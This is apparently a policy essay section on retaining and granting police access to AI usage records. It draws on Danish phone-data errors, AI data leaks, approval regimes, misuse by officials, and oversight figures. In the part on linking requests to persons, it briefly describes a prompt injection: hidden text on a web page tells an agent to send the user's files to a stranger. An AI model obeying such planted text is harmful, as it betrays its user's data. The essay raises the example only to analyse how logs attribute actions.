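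In August 2019 Denmark's chief prosecutor stopped the use of phone data in court for two months. Denmark released 32 prisoners during the review, according to Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark*. Many were probably awaiting trial, because the halt also covered hearings on pre-trial detention. The Copenhagen Post (2021) reports that the head of the national police resigned in December.

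Danish authorities initially listed more than 10,000 cases for review. The most complete account is Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen's *Afrapportering* (2021), the final report of the independent group that supervised the review. An automated comparison found errors in 1,939 of about 38,000 data requests (5%), across 869 cases. A task force then examined about 5,000 convictions in which the defendant had denied guilt and gone to prison, and found none that prosecutors should try to reopen. Local police also reviewed 840 unsolved cases of violent and similar crime, but the corrected data didn't solve any of them.

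This is good evidence that the errors caused few if any wrongful convictions, though the reviewers were assessing whether the evidence as a whole could support each conviction. In one case the task force found errors that could have affected the outcome, but decided that the legal conditions for reopening the case were not met. About 2,500 lower-priority cases didn't get the full review.

The police could check old cases only because they still had most of the companies' original files. In one murder investigation, officers recovered the missing data by converting the originals again, according to a police statement to Denmark's parliament. But the Telecenter held data from more cases than the deletion rules suggested, and in June 2019 the chief prosecutor suspended deletion without a legal basis. In 2021 the data protection agency criticised the police and ordered them to delete data, according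 to JURIST's *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data* (2021). A retention law could avoid this conflict by letting police keep the original file, sealed, until the last appeal is over.

Danish prosecutors must now give the court the original data, any converted version, a report on the quality checks and a note on known sources of error. Since January 2022 an independent body, Bevismiddeltilsynet (2023), has supervised how police and prosecutors handle technical evidence. Mistakes can also give police too much data. Some phone companies wrongly sent police information about the other party to a call (Rigspolitiet, 2023), and the NSA deleted its phone records in 2018 after a similar problem.

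AI companies' logs will probably vary at least as much as Danish phone records, because they often change their products. A retention law should therefore specify a common format for companies' answers to police. Otherwise police will have to write conversion software for every company and update it whenever that company's logs change.

### Leaks of AI records

The clearest leak of AI metadata came in November 2025, when an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a supplier that OpenAI used to analyse visits to its API website. The data included some API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and account identifiers. OpenAI said the attacker got no prompts, replies, usage records, passwords or API keys. The leak put customers at higher risk of receiving emails that impersonated OpenAI, but it did not reveal what they had used AI for.

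Leaks of conversations have been much more revealing. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chats and secret keys. In early 2026 a researcher found that an app called Chat & Ask AI had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app ran on models from larger AI companies, but their security could not protect the app's copy of the chats.

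In mid-2025 two researchers got into the system behind McDonald's hiring chatbot, made by Paradox.ai, using "123456" as both the username and password. The login exposed job applicants' chats and could have given the researchers access to up to 64 million applicant records, though Paradox.ai said they had viewed only a handful.

Some chatbot conversations became public without a break-in. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, and OpenAI removed the option. *Forbes* then found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in search results. Users had pressed a share button that didn't warn them their conversations could appear there.

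In several of these cases, researchers found the weakness and the company fixed it, so exposed records weren't necessarily stolen. The DeepSeek case is the most directly relevant to a retention law because the company kept technical logs and users' chats in the same database, and one mistake exposed both. A company that must keep metadata for six months should store it so that no single login gives access to both the metadata and the chats.

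### Protecting the stored records

Technical separation can also keep names away from activity. Suppose an AI company has to keep records of Anna's requests.

1. It replaces her account number in the activity log with a code, which it computes from the number and a secret key.
2. It keeps her name and contact details in another file, encrypted with a different key.
3. When police bring an approved request about Anna, one team finds her account and computes the code. Another team, which can't open the customer file, retrieves the activity under that code.

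The secret key in the first step is essential. If the company computed the code from a phone number alone, a thief making a billion attempts a second could compute the codes of all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers in ten seconds and look for matches.

A thief who copied only the activity log would get no names, but might still recognise Anna from her pattern of use. The company can make this harder by changing the key every month, which also changes Anna's code. The thief then couldn't easily link her records from one month to the next, but the company could still compute all her codes. These protections don't help if one administrator can access both teams' systems.

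A tamper-evident log shows whether someone has altered old entries. For each entry, the company computes a short fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

*f*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*f*<sub>n−1</sub>, *entry*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *H* is a function whose output, the fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the input changes. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The company should send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day, because otherwise an insider could edit an entry and recompute the fingerprints from that point on. The method can't detect an entry that was wrong from the start, so a Danish phone company could have kept a perfect chain of fingerprints for records that put a mast in the wrong town.

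Deletion is difficult because companies make backups. One solution is to encrypt each day's records with a new key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including the backups. If police have a preservation order for one account, the company copies that account's records under another key before the deadline. Destroying the key doesn't erase copies that staff have already decrypted and loaded into another system, for example to analyse sales, so a deletion rule must cover those too.

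The company can delete entries on schedule and still keep a tamper-evident log, because it can delete an entry and keep its fingerprint. But a thief might guess what a short entry said and confirm the guess by comparing fingerprints. To prevent this, the company adds a random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and deletes that number with the entry.

Tests of data quality need to catch different kinds of error. Since late 2018 the Telecenter has advised police to compare the number of rows before and after conversion, which finds missing rows but not masts recorded in the wrong place. Police discovered that some internet-based calls were missing from a phone company's records after a wiretap had picked up a call that the records didn't contain. An AI company could similarly check its usage log against its billing system.

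A company could also send test requests at known times and check that each one appears correctly in the log. If the log loses 1% of entries at random, 300 test requests have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. But losses are often not random. The Danish software dropped whole sections of certain files, so the company should test every product and route, and repeat the tests after each update.

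### Linking a request to a person

Even an accurate AI usage record identifies only an account or a key, not the person who typed the request.

People in a household may share one subscription and one home connection, so the name, payment card and IP address all identify whoever pays. Device identifiers can distinguish people who use their own phones, but not people who share a laptop. Sharing is less of a problem with phones, because most people carry their own.

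Thieves also resell access to other people's accounts. In early 2025 Microsoft described a group that had stolen customers' keys to its OpenAI service and sold access to people who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. A key in Microsoft's logs would have led investigators to the paying customer it was stolen from.

Resellers can mix many people's requests together. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities, it said one network of resellers had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and had mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When an honest app maker sends all its users' requests under one key, OpenAI lets it attach a scrambled code for each user, so that OpenAI can act against one user without learning that user's identity. Investigators can ask the app maker which user a code belongs to, but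 this works only if the app maker supplies accurate codes and keeps its own records.

AI agents can also take actions that no one using the account wanted. Suppose Anna asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains hidden text telling the agent to send her files to a stranger. If the agent obeys, a log of accounts and tool calls shows that Anna's agent sent the files. To clear her, an investigator needs to know that the instruction came from the page. The log could label each action as prompted by the user's request, a scheduled task or outside text, but software may assign the wrong label, and checking it requires the content.

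Other people can also take over an agent's account. In early 2026, Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had exposed about 1.5 million agents' keys, so anyone who found the keys could have posted as those agents. About 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of nearly 90 each. An owner with that many agents may not know what each one did, even if no keys were stolen.

Police should treat an AI usage record as a lead to an account and look for other evidence of who was using it, such as files on a suspect's device. Courts could require every AI log to come with a note on known errors, as phone data now does in Danish courts. The note should also cover missing entries. In July 2019 Denmark's chief prosecutor told prosecutors to be very careful about treating a missing phone record as proof that no call was made. A missing AI record is even weaker evidence that a person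 didn't use AI, because they may have used another account, another company's service or a model on their own computer.

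## Controlling who may see the records and for what

Encryption and separate storage protect records from thieves, but not from officials who have the right to request them. An access rule must specify who approves a request, which crimes justify one, and what the agency may do with the records it receives.

### Who approves a request

In Australia, a detective investigating a burglary can get three months of call records for one phone number if a senior officer in the same agency approves the request. Internal approval is quick, and the officer knows enough about police work to spot a pointless request. But the officer also wants the burglary solved, and no outsider sees the request unless an inspector later happens to pick that file.

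When British police want phone records, a specialist in the force first checks whether the phone company can supply them and whether a narrower request would do. Civil servants in an independent office under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner then approve the request, refuse it or send it back for changes. If someone's life is in danger, a senior police officer can approve the request at once, but that approval lapses after three days. The intelligence agencies can approve their own requests on national security grounds, but the High Court ruled in 2022 that they need independent approval when they are only investigating crime.

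Mildebrath and González Vidal found that the vast majority of EU countries require judicial review, usually in advance, of police access to traffic and location data, while police can usually get names and addresses even for ordinary crimes. A judge has the least stake in the investigation, but judicial review takes the most time. Australian agencies approve roughly 300,000 requests a year. If a judge spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 75,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for more than 40 judges.

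Some countries add protection for journalists. British police need a Judicial Commissioner's approval to use phone records to identify a journalist's source. Australian police need a warrant, and a lawyer called a public interest advocate can argue against it, though the journalist isn't told. But they need the warrant only for the journalist's own records. If they suspect a particular civil servant of leaking, they can get that person's call records without a warrant and look for the newspaper's number. Lawyers have less protection. Britain's code of practice tells officers to take special care with lawyers' records, and Australia's warrant scheme doesn't cover lawyers.

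### What the EU court requires

The leading EU case on approving access to records began with small thefts in Estonia. A court sentenced the defendant to two years in prison for stealing goods and cash, using another person's bank card, and committing violence against people involved in court proceedings. Some of the evidence came from phone records that police had obtained with the prosecutor's permission.

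In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court or an independent administrative body with no part in the investigation must approve police access to traffic and location data. Estonia's prosecutors didn't qualify because they directed the investigation and argued the case in court, even though the law required them to be objective and to look for evidence in the defendant's favour. In an emergency, police can get the data first if the review follows shortly afterwards. The Court of Justice also held that police can obtain the data only for serious crime or serious threats to public security, even if they want just a few days of records.

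In 2022 the court applied the same test to the Irish murder case in which it refused to treat serious crime as a threat to national security. In Ireland a senior police officer approved requests with help from a specialist unit, and the court found that this arrangement wasn't independent either. Ireland's Supreme Court still upheld the murder conviction in 2024. Prosecutors can therefore sometimes use evidence obtained in breach of the access rules, which weakens the incentive to follow those rules.

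Countries have some freedom to decide which crimes are serious. In a 2024 case from Bolzano, Italy, about two stolen mobile phones, the court accepted Italy's threshold, which allowed access for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. But it said the judge must be able to refuse access if the offence in the particular case is plainly not serious. Poland has no threshold of seriousness, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal. It also made half of all the requests in the European Commission's 2011 figures, which suggests that police ask for far more when the law restricts them less.

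The rule on names is the hardest part of the case law to apply to an AI service. In the 2024 Hadopi judgment, the court held that the French copyright agency usually didn't need prior approval to learn who had a given IP address. But the agency already knew which film or song the person had shared. If it matched the same person to such files a third time, the titles together might reveal something private, such as sexual orientation or political views. A court or independent body therefore had to approve the third match, and the review couldn't be fully automated.

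Police who ask an AI company for a user's name often already have a prompt the user wrote, perhaps from a screenshot or someone else's phone. The company's answer then links a named person to that prompt, which may be about an illness or a marriage. Under the Hadopi reasoning, a request for a name should therefore often need prior approval when it comes with the text of a chat, even though it looks like the least intrusive kind of request.

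### American law from *Smith* to *Carpenter*

American courts started from the opposite assumption, that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a company. In 1976, a robbery victim in Baltimore began to get threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police had the phone company record the numbers dialled from the home of a suspect, Michael Lee Smith, without a warrant, and he called the victim that same day. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Constitution, because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the phone company and could not reasonably expect them to stay private.

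This reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, supported much of the later collection of phone records, including the NSA's bulk programme. The Supreme Court limited it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone location records for Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a series of shop robberies. The records contained 12,898 locations, about 100 a day. The FBI had a court order, which required only reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. The court held, by five votes to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. It reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone, and that the phone logs their location without their doing anything beyond switching it on.

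These cases leave it unclear how courts would treat AI usage records. Prompts and replies are content, and investigators normally get a search warrant for them. They can usually get a name, an email address and payment details with a subpoena. Months of request times, IP addresses and token counts fall between these two categories. The government can argue that *Smith* applies, because a user sends each request on purpose, just as Smith dialled each number. A defendant can reply that the log shows when he sleeps and where he works, which is what troubled the court in *Carpenter*. The defendant's argument gets stronger as people depend more on AI at work, and stronger still with agents, because they send requests even while their users are asleep.

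### How officials have misused access

In 2014 it emerged that London's Metropolitan Police had secretly obtained the phone records of Tom Newton Dunn, political editor of *The Sun*, to find out who had told the paper about a minister's row with officers in Downing Street. The official who inspected the use of phone data at the time looked for similar cases, and reported in February 2015 that 19 police forces had made 608 applications over three years to find journalists' sources, in 34 investigations. They had obtained the records of 82 journalists. Senior officers in those forces had approved the applications, as the law then allowed.

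The government quickly changed the rules so that police needed a judge's approval. Within months, Police Scotland had obtained data five times without that approval while trying to find out who had leaked details of a murder inquiry. A stricter rule therefore isn't enough if the phone company will still give data to an officer who ignores it.

Similarly, the Australian Federal Police admitted in April 2017 that an officer had obtained a journalist's call records without the warrant that the new retention law required. The investigators said they hadn't known about the requirement.

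The largest numbers of breaches come from Canberra and involve ordinary requests. In 2015 the police there obtained metadata more than 3,000 times without valid authority because of a gap in the paperwork naming the approving officers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects how agencies use the data, later examined 1,713 cases between 2015 and 2019 in which the same force had obtained a phone's location, and found that only nine fully complied with the law. The Ombudsman couldn't rule out that unlawfully obtained locations had contributed to prosecutions.

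Most of these breaches were probably careless, and many of the requests might have been approved if officers had made them properly. But nobody can tell a careless request from a dishonest one when the reasons aren't on file. The simplest remedy is a technical control that would release an AI company's data only after checking an approval number directly with the court or office that issued it.

Officials also look up people they know. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator that staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems in 12 confirmed cases over ten years, mostly to check on partners, former partners or other personal contacts. One man searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access. Misuse of ordinary police databases is much more common. The Associated Press found that between 2013 and 2015 American officers who misused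 them were fired or suspended, or resigned, more than 325 times.

A detective who wants to check on a former girlfriend can do it in seconds if he can search the database himself. To get her call records from a phone company, he has to invent a case and persuade somebody else to approve it. He would have to do the same to get her chatbot history from an AI company, which is a good reason to leave AI records with the companies and not give police direct access.

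### How Australia's list of agencies grew back

Before 2015, any Australian public body that enforced a law carrying a fine, or that protected public revenue, could ask phone companies for metadata, and about 80 bodies did. When the government proposed mandatory retention, critics objected that councils and minor regulators would be able to search two years of everyone's records. Parliament limited access to about 20 law enforcement agencies, plus the security service ASIO, and supporters of the law presented this limit as one of its main safeguards.

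By early 2016, 61 of the bodies left off the list had applied to regain access, including Australia Post, a greyhound racing regulator and a council in Sydney.

Bodies outside the list could still get data through an older provision, section 280 of the Telecommunications Act, which lets a phone company disclose data when any other law requires or authorises it. Many regulators and councils have a general power to demand documents, and they used it to demand phone records. In 2020 the telecom industry's association told a parliamentary committee that at least 87 bodies outside the list had asked for data, including councils and the animal welfare charity RSPCA. That October the committee recommended repealing the part of section 280 that made this possible.

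This is *secondary use*, the use of records for a purpose other than the one that justified keeping them. It required no change to the retention law or its list. An AI retention law would be just as exposed, since tax offices, professional regulators and school inspectors also have general powers to demand documents. To prevent this, the law would need to make its own access procedure the only way to get the records it makes companies keep, whatever other laws allow.

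Australia did restrict access in civil lawsuits, where the parties generally can't obtain data that a phone company keeps only because of the retention law. Without that rule, two years of location records could have turned up in divorce cases. The rule doesn't cover data that the company would have kept anyway for its business.

### What governments ask AI companies for

AI companies receive few government requests, but the number is growing fast. The figures in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data.

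| Company and period | Account details and other metadata | Prompts, replies and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

In OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025, the 209 successful requests produced data on 392 accounts, counting each type of request separately. A year earlier, OpenAI had received 71 requests of all kinds. The total was 794 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which doesn't list how many succeeded. These counts exclude national security requests, which US law lets companies publish only as a range. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to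 249.

Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* also lists seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. Investigators are therefore already having AI records preserved without a retention mandate. Anthropic says it notifies users when a government requests their data, unless the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for content but only 65% of requests for metadata, even though prompts are more sensitive than metadata. This may be because requests for content need a warrant, which a judge has usually checked, while requests for metadata can be made by subpoena, and subpoenas contain more mistakes. OpenAI doesn't publish its reasons for not supplying data, so the figures can't show how often it had already deleted the records.

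The low number of requests weakens a common argument against judicial approval, that judges couldn't handle the workload. At 15 minutes each, the 794 requests OpenAI received would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of one judge's time, spread over the courts of every country that sent them. Even ten times as many would be a small burden. A country that wants a judge to approve access to AI records would find it much easier to start now than after police have got used to a quicker process.

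The requests will also reveal more about users. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, academics and rights groups. In it, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that an agent connected to someone's email, browser and work chat may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords. Police can get these from the AI company only if it stores them and can link them to a user, so a product designer who decides whether to keep an agent's screenshots also affects what police can obtain with a warrant.

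### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

Most requests start with a known person or account, but in a reverse search police start with a fact and ask who fits it. The 2025 federal warrant for the ChatGPT user who had shared his prompts with an undercover agent was a reverse search. Abdalla considers that request properly limited but warns that police could misuse the technique without safeguards.

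How intrusive a reverse search is depends almost entirely on its wording. A search for a distinctive 40-word prompt typed on a known day will probably match one account. A search for everyone who asked which poisons leave no trace could return thousands of crime writers, nurses and worried parents. Neither the judge nor the police can tell from the application whether a search will match one person or thousands.

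A sensible procedure would have the company run the search first and tell the judge only how many accounts match, without naming anyone. If one or two match, the judge could let police have the names. If 3,000 match, police would have to narrow the search by date, place or exact words, or drop it. EU countries would probably need a step like this anyway, because searching everyone's chats resembles the automated analysis that the Court of Justice allows only for national security.

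### The New York Times' demand for chat logs

The largest known disclosure of AI conversations came from a civil lawsuit, not the police. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and argued that users who got an article that way might be especially likely to delete the chat.

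1. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the order to preserve ChatGPT outputs, which exempted business and education accounts and customers with zero data retention.
2. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep most of what it had already saved.
3. The newspapers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million. It then proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.
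4. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.
5. Later, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data for their articles.
6. In early November 2026 the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

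OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls to argue for more privacy. Stein rejected the comparison because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. His reasoning is close to that of *Smith v. Maryland*, but it covers what people wrote and not just whom they called.

A court order restricts what the newspapers' lawyers can do with the chats, and they are looking for copied articles rather than secrets. But a user who described a rare illness and a small town may still be recognisable after names are removed. Individual account owners have more protection in ordinary lawsuits, where OpenAI (2026) promises to notify them before it discloses anything, if the law allows.

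A retention mandate would make such disputes more frequent because there would always be records to request. Australia's ban on civil use is therefore worth copying. It would not have stopped the New York Times, though, because OpenAI had most of those chats for its own reasons, and a judge ordered it to keep the rest.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Standard reports that 27 people were injured. The attacker also died.

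OpenAI had closed an account belonging to the attacker in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that staff who reviewed the flagged account had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral.

About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the Canadian police, but managers decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm critical of OpenAI, and its account draws on press reports. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. OpenAI also argued that reporting users too readily could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

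OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. When it found the attacker's second account, it passed that on too.

Nobody can say whether a call in June would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the household. They had visited several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there but later returned them. A report of violent chats might have led them to look again, or they might have added it to a file that hadn't led to action before. OpenAI says it would now report the account. O'Leary wrote that the company had changed its criteria some months earlier, so that a user no longer had to name a target, a method and a time to meet them. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

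British Columbia's premier demanded a legal duty to report. The federal government has so far responded with Bill C-34, an online safety bill introduced in June. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). The province's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In late September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

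The investigation has widened. Holliday (2026) reported in *'I shot them'* that in October a 30-year-old from Washington state was facing a conspiracy charge over the shooting. If others were involved, preserved chats may matter at their trials, whatever use those chats could have been in June 2025.

### Warnings, emergencies and judges

Requiring a judge's approval limits what police can ask a company for, but not what the company volunteers. OpenAI made more than 200 voluntary referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 146 government requests for content that it received in the first half of the year. Referrals may therefore already be the more common way for police to learn what a ChatGPT user wrote. OpenAI also made 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026, which US law requires.

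OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation comes to be reported to the police. Automated systems flag the conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation, and mental health experts help with difficult ones. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how the number compared with earlier quarters. One of the two example cases OpenAI gave involved a farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of talking with ChatGPT for two months about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody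 and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

If the accusation in this case is true, the referral may have saved a child, and no judge could have authorised a search in time because no one outside OpenAI knew there was anything to look for. If the accused was writing fiction, or if the chatbot had steered him, the chatbot's missing replies are the evidence he needs. A referral should therefore include both sides of the relevant conversation but not the rest of the account, which police can ask a judge for permission to search.

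A legal duty to report would push companies to report more users, because a company that fails to report a future killer faces a fine and terrible publicity, while one that reports a harmless teenager usually faces neither. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with violence. Users contested 398,000 bans and won about 42,000 times, or roughly one in ten, which gives some idea of the error rate. A duty that covered every ban would send the police millions of reports, many of them wrong.

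American law requires companies to report child abuse images they find, but not to search for them. If Congress required searches, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, and the searches would then need a warrant. A duty to report violent plans would likewise have to cover only the plans companies find, so a company could avoid reporting by searching less.

Police have a strong case for getting records quickly when they already know of a danger. If someone has posted a suicide note or threatened a school, people may die while police wait two days for a judge. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* allows the company to disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is at risk of death or serious injury. The company did so for only one of ten emergency requests in late 2025. The other nine may have been weak, or the company may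 have been too cautious, and outsiders cannot tell which. The company has reason to be cautious, because criminals have obtained customer data from Apple and Meta by posing as police officers with urgent requests.

The EU court's rule for emergencies would suit both sides better than leaving the decision to a company. Police would get the data at once, and a judge would review the request within a day or two. If the judge found no real emergency, the police would have to delete the data and could not use it in court. For a crime already committed, police seldom need the data the same day. They can have the company preserve the records immediately and then ask a judge for access.

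## Auditing the regime and measuring its effect on users

A judge who approves a request sees only that case. An overseer assessing the whole regime needs to know how many requests police make, how often reviewers refuse them, how many people the requests affect, how often something goes wrong, and what investigators achieve with the data. Britain and Australia publish unusually detailed figures, but neither country publishes all of these.

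### What the British and Australian figures show

The British figures come from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO, the commissioner's office, approves most police requests for metadata and inspects the agencies that make them. The Australian request counts come from the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026). In *Ombudsman Oversight of Covert Electronic Surveillance* (2025), Commonwealth Ombudsman Anderson describes what his inspectors found.

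| Measure | UK, 2024 | Australia, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 345,567 | 364,868 for existing data, 49,482 for future data |
| Items of data obtained | About 1.4 million | Not given |
| People affected | Not given | Not given |
| Requests refused | 65, with another 29,129 sent back for changes | Not given |
| Errors | 1,730 | No total; inadequate records at 8 of 22 agencies |
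| Age of the data | Not given | About 96% no more than a year old |
| Arrests or convictions | Not given | Not given for metadata |

The Australian and British figures don't show which country's police look at more people's records. Australia has about 27 million people and Britain about 69 million, so Australian agencies appear to make well over twice as many requests per head. But a British request covers about four items of data on average. If each Australian request for existing data covered only one item, British agencies would have obtained 20 items for every 1,000 people and Australian agencies 13. The British total also includes the intelligence agencies, while the Australian total leaves out the security service ASIO.

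Counting people would be better, but it also matters who they are. A police search for a missing teenager's phone and one for a journalist's source count the same in a total. About 30% of the items that British law enforcement agencies sought concerned somebody other than a suspect, such as a victim, a witness or a vulnerable person.

British reviewers refused about one request in 5,000. That could mean that officers prepare their requests well or that reviewers approve nearly anything. Reviewers sent requests back in about 9% of decisions, most often because the officer hadn't shown why the data was necessary, which suggests that they do read the requests. An overseer could test the reviewers directly by slipping in deliberately flawed requests and counting how many were approved.

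Error counts are even harder to interpret, because an agency that checks its work finds more mistakes. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets (large collections of data mostly about people of no interest to it) rose from 43 to 113 in a year, which IPCO attributes to stricter auditing. A police force that reported no errors would be more worrying, because it could mean the force wasn't checking for them.

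In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's inspectors read a selection of each agency's files, question its staff and check whether it has fixed earlier problems. Victoria Police made more requests for existing data than any other agency, and most of the files inspected there didn't contain enough information to justify the request, which nobody could have learned from the number of requests alone. Because the inspectors concentrate on the areas they consider riskiest, they would also need a random sample to estimate what share of all requests is faulty.

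The counts can be wrong. IPCO found signs of double counting in the figures public bodies sent it for 2022 and 2023. Its *Correspondence* page also corrects a 2025 chart that left out many applications. Australia may be able to check its agencies' counts against the companies' disclosures, which the telecom regulator, ACMA, reports separately in its *Telcos and law enforcement report 2024–25* (2025). If the companies' count were much higher than the agencies', the agencies' files would probably be missing some requests.

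The most useful Australian figure is the age of the data requested, because it helps show whether agencies need data to be kept for two years. About 4% of the requests with a recorded age were for data more than a year old. But the Department of Home Affairs counts a lookup of a current customer's name as zero months old, so the data looks newer than it would if the table covered only call records.

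Neither country shows what metadata achieves. Australia reports that information from wiretaps contributed to 2,156 arrests and 1,004 convictions in the year, but it gives no such figures for metadata, which police use far more often. *Figures and statistics regarding data retention*, a page by German campaigners against retention, summarises a Max Planck Institute study that did trace results, using 1,257 requests from 2005, before Germany had a retention mandate. Companies couldn't fully answer 4% of the requests because the data was gone. About a third of the suspects in the affected cases still went to court on other evidence, while only 28% of the investigations that got all the data led to an indictment.

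Those last two figures don't show that the data was useless, because the cases may have differed in other ways. But the study compared requests that succeeded with requests that failed, a comparison that can't be made from an annual count of requests.

### Notice, complaints, penalties and expiry dates

Australian police don't have to tell the people whose metadata they obtain, so, as Anderson points out, those people have no opportunity to complain. In Britain, the commissioner must inform someone only if a public authority's error caused them significant harm and telling them is in the public interest. He investigated nine potentially serious metadata errors in 2024, in which officers trying to protect someone in a crisis had gone to the wrong address. He decided that the people at those addresses hadn't suffered significant harm, so he notified nobody.

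The British duty to tell people about harmful errors also excludes mistakes by phone companies. In early 2024 IPCO learned that a fault at one company had produced anomalies in the records it sent to police, and that every police force was affected to some degree. The commissioner concluded that nobody had been harmed. Even if someone had been, he would have had no duty to tell them, because the fault was the company's. An AI law should require that people be told about errors that harm them, whoever caused the errors.

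Notice worked better in an American case about an online service. In December 2010 prosecutors obtained a secret court order for the Twitter account data, including IP addresses, of several people connected with WikiLeaks, one of them a member of Iceland's parliament. Twitter persuaded the court to lift the secrecy and told the users, who contested the order. They lost, but a court heard their arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic also promise to notify users where the law allows it, so it matters a great deal how long a government can forbid notice. A law could set a limit of, say, 90 days and require a judge to approve each extension.

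In December 2024 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court for complaints about surveillance, ruled in favour of two journalists from Northern Ireland, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney. It found that police in Belfast and London had unlawfully obtained phone data years earlier, and it awarded each man £4,000 over a separate surveillance operation in 2018. The two men had complained in 2019 because police had arrested them the year before and they suspected they had also been under surveillance. Someone without such a warning would have had no reason to complain to the tribunal.

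A tribunal also depends on what agencies tell it. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes serious and systemic failures at MI5 in a case where the tribunal and the High Court received false evidence. The case concerned a human source rather than retained data, but the tribunal relies on evidence from MI5 in both kinds of case. Overseers therefore need the power to demand original documents. In 2024 Britain's foreign secretary refused to show the commissioner some documents about operations abroad, and the next foreign secretary released them after the commissioner invoked that power.

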